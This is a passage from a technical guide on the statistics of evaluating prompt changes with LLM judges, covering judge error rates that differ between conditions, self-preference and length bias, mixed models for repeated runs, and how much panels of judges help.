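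In the 31%, Baumann and colleagues included every conclusion whose statistical significance changed, even if the p-value only moved from 0.049 to 0.051. Wrong conclusions were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they also occurred well away from it. The models date from the GPT-4o period, and larger ones did better, so current judges would probably make fewer mistakes. The study also compared each model with a single set of human labels, so it doesn't show how often a second group of people would have reached a different conclusion. But the researchers removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, which should have made the models' task easier.

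The same data show why a team should choose its judge before it looks at the effect. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Several judges may pass whatever agreement threshold the support team sets, and if the team tries them all on the full experiment, it can probably find one that favours the new prompt.

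## Testing whether the scorer errs differently between conditions

Suppose the support team chose its judge in advance because it agreed well with human raters. Such a judge could still make a ten-point gain look like a ten-point loss, as the example of two equally accurate judges showed. To rule this out, the team has to check whether the judge errs in the same direction and equally often under both prompts.

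### Equal and unequal error rates

Write $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ for the human pass rates under the old and new prompts, $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the judge's pass rates, and $Se$ and $Sp$ for its sensitivity and specificity. Rearranging the earlier formula for a judged pass rate gives

$$p_c = (1-Sp) + (Se+Sp-1)\,\theta_c$$

where $c$ is 0 or 1. If sensitivity and specificity are the same under both prompts, the first term disappears when we subtract one pass rate from the other:

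$$p_1 - p_0 = (Se+Sp-1)(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

The multiplier is positive for any judge better than chance, so error rates that are equal across conditions shrink the measured effect without reversing it. With Schultzberg's rates of 0.90 and 0.95, the multiplier is 0.85. A team that knows the multiplier can divide the measured effect by it to recover the true effect.

If the rates differ between prompts, we need separate values for each, and the subtraction leaves two extra terms:

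$$p_1 - p_0 = (Se_0+Sp_0-1)(\theta_1-\theta_0) + (Se_1-Se_0)\,\theta_1 - (Sp_1-Sp_0)(1-\theta_1)$$

The first term is the shrunken true effect. The other two are bias and can be present even if the true effect is zero. In Schultzberg's example, the three-point fall in sensitivity, at a human pass rate of 65%, adds a bias of −0.03 × 65 = −1.95 points to the shrunken effect of 1.7, which gives the measured −0.25. A fall of just over 2.6 points would have been enough to reverse the sign.

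A change in the judge's leniency biases the measured effect more than a change in its accuracy. Suppose sensitivity and specificity both rise by three points under the new prompt. At a human pass rate of 65%, the two bias terms partly cancel and add 0.9 points to the measured effect. If sensitivity rises by three points and specificity falls by three, the judge is more lenient on the new outputs, and the bias is three points.

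The judge's error rates can change even if it applies the same standard throughout. Suppose it wrongly fails 5% of good long replies and 20% of good short ones. If 20% of the good replies are short under the old prompt and 40% under the new one, its sensitivity falls from 92% to 89%. This three-point loss, the same as in Schultzberg's example, comes entirely from the change in the replies, so freezing the judge's version and instructions wouldn't prevent it.

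Running more tasks would not help either. Schultzberg calculates that with 1,000 tasks per version and a real gain of 1.6 points, a three-point loss of sensitivity makes the measured effect negative 58% of the time. By the same arithmetic, this would rise to about 76% with 10,000 tasks per version and almost 99% with 100,000.

A team that can't measure the change in error rates may still be able to put a limit on it. If neither rate changes by more than $\bar\eta$ points, the bias can't exceed $\bar\eta$, so the true effect lies between $(p_1-p_0-\bar\eta)/0.85$ and $(p_1-p_0+\bar\eta)/0.85$ for this judge. With a limit of three points, the measured change of −0.25 points is compatible with a true change anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2. The support team's five-point gain would be compatible with a true gain of 2.4 to 9.4 points, so changes in the error rates within that limit couldn't reverse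 its direction. But the team would need human ratings from both prompts to justify the three-point limit.

### Comparing people and judge on the same outputs

The team can test for unequal errors directly. It draws a random sample of outputs from each prompt, preferably for the same tasks, and has both the raters and the judge score all of them without knowing which prompt produced them. It then fits a mixed model with the grader, the condition and their interaction:

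$$Y_{icrg} = \alpha + \delta X_c + \gamma G_g + \omega X_c G_g + u_i + v_{icr} + \varepsilon_{icrg}$$

Here $G_g$ is 0 for a human score and 1 for a judge's score. $\delta$ is the effect of the new prompt measured by human scores. $\gamma$ is how far the judge's average exceeds the human average under the old prompt, and $\omega$ is how much larger that gap is under the new prompt. The effect measured by the judge's scores is therefore $\delta + \omega$. As before, $u_i$ is the effect of the item. $v_{icr}$ is the effect of the individual output, which allows for the similarity between its two scores.

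The coefficient $\omega$ is the grader-by-condition interaction. When every sampled output has both scores, the team can also estimate it by regressing the residuals on condition, with a random intercept for each item. With either method, the team should look at the interval for $\omega$ as well as the p-value.

### Scores on a scale

For scores from 1 to 10, an ordinary regression treats the step from 5 to 6 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, though graders may not use the scale that way. In their Skewed Score framework, Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use an ordered logistic model instead. The model gives each output a position $\phi$ on a continuous scale that nobody observes, and cutpoints divide this scale into the possible scores. An output whose position, plus some random noise, falls between the third and fourth cutpoints gets a 4. For each cutpoint $c_j$,

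$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}\le j)}{P(\text{score}>j)} = c_j - \phi, \qquad \phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{grader, model}}$$

The analysis estimates the cutpoints from the data, so the steps between scores can have different widths. The last term has a separate value for each pairing of a grader with an AI model. For the prompt test, the prompt would replace the AI model.

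The framework is Bayesian, so each effect comes with a credible interval, a range that contains the effect with a stated probability given the data and the statistical model's assumptions. In one worked example, a fictional researcher checks whether two judges favour AI models from their own families. Adding the pairing terms slightly improves the statistical model's predictions, and the estimates suggest self-preference, but some intervals overlap and she would need more data to be sure. Dubois and colleagues simulated all the scores in their examples, so the examples show how to look for a bias but not how common or large such biases are in real judges.

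An interaction can appear on one scale but not another. Suppose people pass 50% of the old outputs and 60% of the new ones, and the judge is more lenient than people by the same amount in log-odds under both prompts. If the judge passes 88% of the old outputs, it will pass about 92% of the new ones. A log-odds model will show no interaction, even though the gain has shrunk from ten percentage points to less than four. A team that plans to report its gain in percentage points should therefore test the interaction in percentage points too.

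### Four judges and fifteen counselling experts

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, ran an interaction test with real judges, using 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. One language model played the counsellor and another played a client with a problem at work. There were three conditions:

- GPT-4-turbo with a one-line instruction to be supportive and encouraging
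- GPT-4-turbo with a structured prompt
- Claude 3 Opus with the same structured prompt

The structured prompt required two reflections on the client's words before each question, set the order of the questions, and discouraged advice. Each condition had six sessions, one for each combination of the client's sex and age group.

Fifteen counselling experts rated the transcripts from 1 to 5. They read all three sessions for a client profile together, in random order, under the labels Moon, Star and Sun, and each transcript received eight to ten ratings. They rated overall quality, empathy, partnership with the client, and two skills from motivational interviewing, a method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. These skills are encouraging the client to talk about changing ("change talk") and softening the client's arguments for staying the same ("sustain talk"). Four judges then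 scored every transcript three times on each of the five measures.

All four judges scored overall quality higher than the experts did, by an average of 1.17 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.37 for Claude Fable 5, 1.53 for GPT-5.5 and 1.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The gaps between judges and experts also varied by condition. The interaction between evaluator and condition was significant for four of the five measures, but not for empathy (p = 0.115).

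Kiuchi and colleagues report average scores for each condition, so one can calculate the effect each judge would have found. The table shows this effect for replacing GPT-4-turbo's one-line instruction with the structured prompt.

| Measure | Experts | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | +0.83 | −0.47 | +0.20 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
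| Encouraging change talk | +0.88 | +0.56 | +2.19 | +1.00 | +1.28 |
| Softening sustain talk | +0.33 | −0.47 | +0.23 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Partnership | +1.11 | +1.39 | +2.92 | +1.19 | +1.89 |
| Empathy | +0.93 | +0.53 | +1.11 | +0.84 | +1.25 |

The experts found the structured prompt clearly better overall than the one-line instruction. A developer who relied on GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 would have concluded that the structured prompt made the counselling worse. GPT-5.5 scored the sessions with the one-line instruction 2.22 points higher than the experts did, but those with the structured prompt only 0.92 points higher, so its estimate of the prompt's effect was 1.30 points below theirs. A developer who relied on Opus 4.8 would have seen almost no overall change, even though its scores were, on average, the closest to the experts' across the five measures.

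The judges did better on more specific questions. The average effect across the four specific measures is 0.81 for the experts, and it has the same direction for all four judges, at 0.50 for GPT-5.5, 1.61 for Gemini, 0.79 for Opus and 1.14 for Fable. This is an after-the-fact calculation on a single set of sessions, but it suggests that a team should compare its judge's effects on specific criteria with its effect on a single overall mark.

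The judges' written reasons suggest why the overall scores went wrong. Kiuchi and colleagues found that in these reasons the judges often rewarded a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress towards a plan, whereas the experts criticised directive counselling and shallow reflection of feelings. The structured prompt discouraged advice, so it may have removed something the judges valued more than the experts did.

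The human ratings have weaknesses too. A single expert's ratings of overall quality had a reliability of only 0.25, the experts had no joint training, and some were co-authors of the paper. Averaging reduces much of the noise, and a paired analysis estimated the experts' overall effect at 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 1.16. The human effect is therefore fairly well established for these 18 sessions, though a new set of sessions might give a different effect. Older models generated all the conversations in April 2024.

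### What a non-significant interaction leaves open

The empathy result does not show that the judges measured that effect correctly. Their estimates ranged from 0.53 to 1.25, compared with the experts' 0.93. When Kiuchi and colleagues reanalysed the same scores with an ordinal model, the p-value for the interaction fell from 0.115 to 0.012. They also simulated the study repeatedly, assuming an interaction as large as the one they had estimated, and the test detected it only 74% of the time.

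The support team could easily face a worse version of this problem. Suppose people rate 100 outputs from each prompt, and the judge disagrees with them on about 10% of each set. The residuals then have a standard deviation of roughly 0.32, and if the outputs are independent, the standard error of the interaction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{100}+\frac{0.10}{100}} \approx 0.045$$

or 4.5 percentage points. If the estimated interaction is +2 points, its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +11. The result isn't significant, but subtracting that range from the measured gain of five points leaves a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 12. If the judge's unequal errors had created the entire five-point gain, a test of this size would have detected the problem only about one time in five.

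The team therefore needs to show that the interaction is small, not just fail to detect it. Dubois and colleagues recommend a region of practical equivalence, a range around zero in which any difference is too small to matter. If the whole credible interval lies inside this region, the team can treat the judge and the human as equivalent.

They apply this to the average difference between a judge and a human, and mention a common default of ±0.1 standard deviations, or about ±0.18 in log-odds. That default would be too wide for the support team's interaction, because a rise of 0.18 in log-odds from a pass rate of 71% is about 3.6 points, most of the gain the team wants to verify.

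The team should instead base the limits on the decision it faces. If it would release the new prompt for any true gain of at least two points, it can tolerate an error of up to three points in a measured gain of five. It should set that margin before seeing the data, then check whether the interval for $\omega$ stays below +3. The interval in the example reaches +11, so the team would need many more human ratings before it could rely on the judge.

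### Self-preference

The interaction test can detect unequal errors from any cause, but it can't identify the cause. To look for the cause, a team can use a probe, which means changing one feature of the outputs or the judging procedure and scoring the outputs again.

One possible cause is that judges favour answers from their own model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it, and all eight judges showed this bias. Differences in answer quality alone can't explain the gap, because the judges were ranking the same answers. But this comparison is only between models, so it doesn't show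 whose ranking people would agree with.

Other recent studies found little or no self-preference. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested judges on university-level mathematical proofs, using a mixed model that accounted for the human score, the judge's strictness and the proof's difficulty. Whether the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the proof made very little difference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had judges score models' selections rather than their writing, so that style could not reveal the source. When the source was hidden, self-preference disappeared. The bias also varies between judges. On one set of comparisons in *UDA* (2025), it ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges underrated their own answers.

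Researchers disagree about self-preference partly because they measure it differently. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better, and recommends accounting for their quality, for example with human scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) similarly subtracts a trusted reference score from the score a judge gives its own answer. To compare two AI models, the team can calculate the judge's mean residual for each. If the judge belongs to the same family as one of them, the difference between the two means includes any self-preference.

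Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) provide data for that calculation in *Proof or Bluff?* They had eleven models attempt the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times each, and human experts marked the proofs out of a total of 42 points. Three models then graded the same proofs using the marking scheme and a correct solution. The table shows how many points too high each model's grades were on average.

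| Grader | Excess for OpenAI's four models | Excess for the seven other models |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Claude 3.7 (Anthropic) | 16.0 | 11.2 |

Of the graders, o4-mini came closest to the human marks, but it also had the largest gap between OpenAI's models and the rest, which was enough to reverse some comparisons. The human experts gave o1-pro 1.2 points and the newer version of DeepSeek-R1 12.6, whereas o4-mini gave them 12.8 and 12.0.

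Petrov and colleagues conclude that o4-mini favoured OpenAI's models, which share its maker, and report that it gave them 41.3% more points. But the formula in their appendix gives the difference expected by chance at the 5% level, so the averages in the table are safer to use. In those averages, Claude 3.7, from a different company, overrated OpenAI's proofs by almost five points more than it overrated the others, which suggests another explanation. Petrov and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models tended to write unusually clear solutions, and both graders may have rewarded clear writing even when the mathematics was wrong.

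In the counselling study, the experts rated the structured sessions by Claude and GPT-4-turbo almost equally, but Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored Claude's sessions higher, by 0.39, 0.56 and 0.55 points respectively. Self-preference could explain the first two gaps but not GPT-5.5's. To test for self-preference, the team can have judges from several model families score the same outputs and check whether only one family shows the preference. If every judge prefers the same outputs, the cause is probably something in the outputs, which may or may not be real quality.

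In the support team's test, both prompts run on the same assistant model, so any fixed bonus the judge gives that model's outputs would cancel out. The bonus could still differ between prompts if one made the replies more like the judge's own writing. Self-preference is a more serious concern when the team changes the assistant's model, especially if the new model comes from the same family as the judge.

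### Length and style

A judge may give longer answers higher scores regardless of their content. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which long clinical answers still received high scores when paired with unrelated questions.

Dubois and colleagues measure this preference by adding a length term to their model, with a separate slope for each grader. The separate slopes matter because people may also prefer longer answers, sometimes for good reasons. A length preference distorts the measured effect only if the judge's slope differs from the human one. Suppose the judge's pass rate rises by two points more than the human pass rate for every extra 100 words. If the new prompt makes replies 150 words longer on average, the judge will overstate the gain by about three points.

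Style is harder to reduce to a single number. In the olympiad study, o3-mini gave its highest score to QwQ, which human experts had given 1.2 points out of 42. Petrov and colleagues suggest that QwQ's simpler attempts were easier for the judge to interpret. They also think Grok 3 and Flash-Thinking may have scored lower because they presented their solutions chaotically or offered several at once. All three explanations are guesses, since nobody rewrote the proofs to test them.

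The support team can do that rewriting on a sample of its old replies, for example by adding an apology and putting the existing content into a list, to match the style of the new ones. People should check that the rewritten replies still offer the same help. If rewriting raises the judge's pass rate by six percentage points and the human raters' by only one, the style alone accounts for about five points of difference between them. The team can test the effect of length in the same way, for example by cutting repetition from the new replies.

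### Position and visible labels

Position bias arises when a judge compares two or more answers and favours one because of its position. The support team's judge marks one reply at a time, so this bias doesn't apply. In a pairwise test, suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good replies 60% of the time. If the new prompt's reply always comes first, it will win 60% of the comparisons without being any better. Alternating the order brings the figure back to 50%. To check for the bias, the team can show every pair in both orders and count how often the judge picks the same position twice.

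*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) measures position, length and family biases as the gap between how often people prefer an answer and how confident the judge is in it. It calculates this gap separately for each group of comparisons, such as those in which the longer answer came second, and for each level of confidence within a group. Otherwise, overconfidence at one level could cancel out underconfidence at another in the average.

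Labels can change scores without any change in the text. In Chae and colleagues' study, judges scored selections of equal quality higher when they were labelled as the judge's own and lower when they were labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them. The labels did not name a model. Revealing real names has less predictable effects. In the medical study, it reduced self-preference by only 0.094 positions, while *UDA* found that it reduced self-preference in larger models and increased it in smaller ones.

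The team can test for label effects without human ratings. It gives the judge the same 200 replies twice in separate calls, labelled once as coming from the old prompt and once from the new one, with the order of the calls shuffled. Any difference between the average scores then comes from the label or from random variation in the judge's scoring.

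## Analysing repeated runs without overstating certainty

If the support team repeated its whole test, it would get a different figure, partly because the judge's scoring varies randomly. The assistant would also write different replies, and a new set of tasks might include fewer refund disputes. Unless the analysis allows for all three sources of variation, the five-point gain can look much more certain than it is.

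### The full mixed model

In the layout recommended earlier, every item runs several times under both prompts. The full model for it is

$$Y_{icrk} = \alpha + \delta X_c + u_i + w_i X_c + v_{icr} + e_{icrk}$$

where $Y_{icrk}$ is the score from the judge's $k$th call on run $r$ of item $i$ under prompt $c$. The constant $\alpha$ is again the average under the old prompt.

| Term | Meaning | Treated as | Claim it supports |
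|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta$ | Average effect of the new prompt | Fixed | About these two prompts |
| $u_i$ | How easy the item is under the old prompt | Random | About tasks like these |
| $w_i$ | How far the effect on this item departs from the average | Random | About tasks like these |
| $v_{icr}$ | Variation from one run of the assistant to the next | Random | About future runs of the same system |
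| $e_{icrk}$ | Variation between repeated judge calls on one output | Random | About future calls to the same judge |

The statistical model has no term for the judge's model or instructions because the team uses only one of each. The estimate is therefore the effect as this judge measures it. The team also assumes that runs don't influence one another, so the statistical model needs no AR(1) term.

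If the judge scores each output only once, the team can't separate $v_{icr}$ from $e_{icrk}$. The effect estimate and its margin of error are still valid. The team can estimate how much the judge itself varies by having it score a sample of outputs several times.

Analysts leave out the random slope, $w_i$, more often than any other term. If the new prompt helps with refund questions but does harm with delivery questions, the average effect depends on which tasks the team happened to collect. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (2013) argues that researchers testing a hypothesis should include every random effect their design justifies.

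Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated the effect of leaving out the random slope. In the support team's terms, the analysis tested whether a new prompt helps one type of task more than another, when in fact it doesn't. With a random intercept but no slope, the analysis found a false difference 17% of the time with four repeats per cell, 27% with eight and 40% with sixteen. With the slope, the rate stayed at about 6%. The rate rose with more repeats when the slope was missing because the analysis treated every repeat as new evidence about the tasks.

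Unnecessary slopes can reduce the chance of detecting a real effect, and a model with too many slopes may fail to converge, as *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* explains for eye-tracking research. The prompt test needs only one slope and has 200 items to estimate it from, so the team should include it.

### What extra runs can buy

Write $\sigma_w$, $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_e$ for the standard deviations of the last three terms. With $n$ items, $R$ runs per prompt and $K$ judge calls per output, the standard error of the effect is

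$$SE(\hat\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_w^2 + \frac{2\sigma_v^2}{R} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{RK}\right)}$$

The twos are there because both prompts contribute noise. The difficulty of the items, $u_i$, drops out because both prompts face the same items.

An evaluation might have 50 items whose individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, with run noise of 0.4 under each prompt, including the judge's own variation. Pass-or-fail scores could produce these values if about half the outputs pass.

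| Runs per prompt | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | ±18 points |
| 5 | 0.055 | ±11 points |
| 10 | 0.049 | ±10 points |
| 100 | 0.043 | ±8.5 points |
| No limit | 0.042 | ±8.3 points |

More runs can't reduce the standard error below $0.3/\sqrt{50} = 0.042$, because they don't measure how the prompt would affect tasks outside the set.

An analyst who pairs up the ten runs and treats the 500 differences as independent gets a standard error of $\sqrt{0.41/500} = 0.029$, which is smaller than it would be even with unlimited runs of the same items. A prompt that makes no difference on average would then appear to have a significant effect about 26% of the time, not 5%. A standard error of 0.029 would be correct for 500 different items with one run each, which would take the same 1,000 outputs. Adding items is therefore more useful than adding runs, unless new items are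 hard to write.

Repeating judge calls reduces the standard error even less. Suppose the judge adds variation of 0.2 to the run noise. With one run and one call, the standard error is 0.099. Ten calls on the same output lower it to 0.091, while ten new runs with one call each lower it to 0.051.

The team can check its linear mixed model with simple arithmetic. For each item, it averages the scores under each prompt and subtracts one average from the other. The mean of the 200 differences is the estimated effect, and their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{200}$ is its standard error. With equal numbers of runs, the effect is the same as the mixed model's, and the standard error is essentially the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling. Its test set contains several paraphrases of each question, so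 the analysis resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases.

AI developers have had these methods for some time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gave formulas for standard errors that account for pairing and for clustering, which is the similarity of scores from the same source. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, standard errors that account for repeated sampling of an item can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. In the 50-item example, the ratio is 1.7 with ten runs and would exceed three with about 38 runs.

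Suppose the support team's item effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the run noise is 0.3. With 200 items and five runs, the standard error is 1.9 points, so the interval around the five-point gain runs from about 1.2 to 8.8. A model without the slope would give a standard error of 1.4 and an interval from 2.2 to 7.8. Treating all 2,000 scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.0 points, which is close to the right answer. This approach ignores both the pairing, which makes the comparison more precise, and the clustering, which makes it less precise. The two errors nearly cancel here, but the team couldn't count on that in its next test.

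### A claim about these tasks or about tasks like them

If the team wants to claim only that the new prompt does better on these 200 tasks, it can treat the tasks as fixed. The standard error then no longer includes the slope variance and falls to 1.3 points. The team can make it as small as it likes by adding runs.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, summarises work by Keller and colleagues. It notes that two language models may differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark but not on the wider population of similar questions. A release decision depends on the comparison across that wider population.

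Published results often use the narrower interval without a clear warning. Messing (2026) reanalysed the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around each model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

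Repeated runs help more when run noise is large relative to the variation between items. Wang found that run noise is usually the larger of the two when two models answer the same questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the runs. Wang's data all come from tests with correct answers, so a judge's helpfulness scores might behave differently.

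Wang also recommends estimating run noise from how much the results for each question vary across runs, rather than from the spread of the overall pass rates for each run. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from overall pass rates had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, can reduce run noise without much reducing the total noise. On a coding test, Wang found that the questions were the main source of noise at a low temperature and the runs were the main source at a high temperature, while the total hardly changed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against changing the temperature to reduce run noise. Changing it could also mean testing a version of the assistant that customers will never use.

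### Pass-or-fail and ordinal scores

A linear model gives the effect on pass-or-fail scores directly in percentage points, which is convenient for comparison with human ratings. But it assumes equal run noise for every item, and an item that passes 99% of the time has almost none. A mixed logistic model avoids this by working with log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{icr}=1)}{P(Y_{icr}=0)} = \alpha + \delta X_c + u_i + w_i X_c$$

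There is no separate run term here because an item with a 70% chance of passing will pass on some runs and fail on others even without one. If the judge scores each output several times, the team should put $v_{icr}$ back, since scores for the same output will resemble one another.

*TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark of medical decisions in simulated mass-casualty events, used a model of this kind. Each language model answered every question nine times, under different prompts and wordings. The analysis included a random intercept for each question and a random slope for each language model within a question. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) also fitted mixed logistic models to repeated runs, but describes only a random intercept for each prompt. If the effects it tested vary from prompt to prompt, Barr's simulations suggest some of its significant results may be false positives.

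In a logistic model, $\delta$ is in log-odds. To get back to percentage points, the team should use the fitted model to predict each item's pass rate under both prompts, then average the differences.

For scores from 1 to 5, the team can add the same item terms to the ordered logistic model described earlier, with its cutpoints $c_j$:

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{icr}\le j)}{P(Y_{icr}>j)} = c_j - (\delta X_c + u_i + w_i X_c)$$

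Dubois and colleagues suggest simulating scores from the fitted model to see how large the effect is in points. An ordinary linear model is often good enough for estimating a difference in averages. It is least reliable when many scores are at the top or bottom of the scale, because a reply that already has the top score of 5 can't score any higher.

### Judge wordings and judge models as sources of error

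The calculations so far treat the judge as fixed, but another competent team might have chosen a different judge model or worded the same criteria differently. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, provides a way to estimate how much such choices matter. A G-study first estimates the variance from each source of variation, called a facet. A D-study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with more or fewer judge models or wordings.

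*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the November 2026 tutorial with the three simulated judge models mentioned earlier, applies the theory to their scores, from 0 to 5, for 120 written requests by learners of English. The reliability of the average score is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_q} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n_q n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_q n_m n_r}}$$

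Here $\sigma^2_p$ is the variance between responses, which is the signal. The next three variances measure how much wordings, models and their combinations change the order of the responses, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the variance between repeated calls. $n_q$, $n_m$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of wordings, models and calls.

In the tutorial's data, the signal variance is 1.089 and the error variances are 0.052, 0.154, 0.072 and 0.108. A single call with one wording and one model therefore has a reliability of 1.089/1.475 = 0.74. The alpha between repeated calls is higher, at 0.91 to 0.94, because a preference specific to one model and wording recurs on every call and so counts as signal.

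| Wordings | Models | Calls per combination | Total calls | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Four calls spread over two wordings and two models improve reliability much more than five identical calls. The reliability of 0.93 for twelve calls is calculated by treating the three models as a random sample, so it supports a claim about capable judge models in general. If the researcher wants to know only what scores these three models would give, the models are treated as fixed and the reliability rises to 0.98.

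The tutorial uses variances chosen for illustration, so a team can't use the table to estimate how reliable its own judge is. But the tutorial does show that averaging scores doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. In its data, every simulated judge was deliberately made to reward length in the same way. The average of the twelve scores correlated at 0.88 with the average of three human raters and met the usual thresholds for automated scoring, but the gap between the judges' scores and the human ones grew by 0.23 points for every extra 9.5 words. The shared bias even increased the apparent reliability, because differences in length counted as differences in quality.

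Reliability of this kind concerns how well scores separate good responses from bad ones, whereas the support team needs the difference between two prompts. A judge's general severity cancels out of that difference, and its odd opinions of particular replies largely average out over 1,000 replies per prompt. What doesn't average out is variation in the effect itself. If the effect varies across judge models with a standard deviation of $\tau_m$ and across wordings with a standard deviation of $\tau_q$, then

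$$SE_{\text{total}}^2 = SE(\hat\delta)^2 + \frac{\tau_m^2}{M} + \frac{\tau_q^2}{Q}$$

for $M$ judge models and $Q$ wordings. This treats the judges' departures from the average effect as independent, and the formula leaves out any interaction between models and wordings.

Neither added term depends on the number of items, so adding items does not reduce either one. If the effects of different judges have a standard deviation of two points, the support team's standard error rises from 1.9 to 2.8, and its interval runs from −0.5 to 10.5. Averaging four judges would reduce the standard error to 2.2.

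### Variance in real evaluations

Messing estimated these sources of error with real models. One test used 141 answers from four language models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges marked each answer safe or unsafe under several wordings of the instructions, with repeated calls. The shares of variance in the average safety score were as follows.

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
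| Differences between judges' averages | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Wordings affecting judges differently | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions alone | Under 0.5% |
| Repeated calls | Under 0.5% |

Variation between repeated calls accounts for a tiny share of the error, partly because the design already averaged over many calls. Messing found that repeated calls on a single answer vary a good deal. Using three judges and three wordings without repeats would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single call per answer. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeats, would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

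The 43.8% measures how much judges differ in the level of safety they report, so it doesn't apply directly to the prompt test. Much of that difference would cancel when one judge scores the outputs of both prompts. The comparison depends on whether judges differ in how they treat the two systems, which Messing acknowledges the analysis doesn't isolate. The support team would have to measure this by having several judges score both sets of outputs.

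Wording also mattered little in a second test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam scored with an answer key instead of a judge, the terms involving prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. But Messing had excluded a fifth wording that didn't ask for a letter, because many of the responses to it were cut off before the answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%. Any estimate of prompt variance therefore depends on which prompts the researcher accepts as equivalent.

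In Messing's safety test and another on political ideology, standard errors that ignored these sources were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Larger samples made the problem worse because they narrowed the intervals around one judge's results. Using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, Messing compared intervals from one judge and one wording with the average over three judges and five wordings. With 2,000 comparisons, intervals that should have contained that average 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time.

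The target in that exercise was the judges' own average, so good coverage doesn't show that the judges agree with people. Messing tested that separately. Averaging over judges and wordings raised agreement with the human voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored each answer from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked a winner directly.

### When a panel of judges helps

A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. If the errors of $k$ judges have the same variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance left after averaging is

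$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

and the panel is worth $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent judges. With uncorrelated errors, nine judges are worth nine. As the panel grows, its worth approaches $1/\rho$.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine models from seven companies were. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, and no panel with that correlation, however large, could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

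The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of these items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two further datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison is slightly unfair to panels, because Kohli needed the human labels to identify the best judge. A team without labels might pick a worse judge, and using a panel would avoid that risk. Kohli also chose the items so that people disagreed strongly on a third of them.

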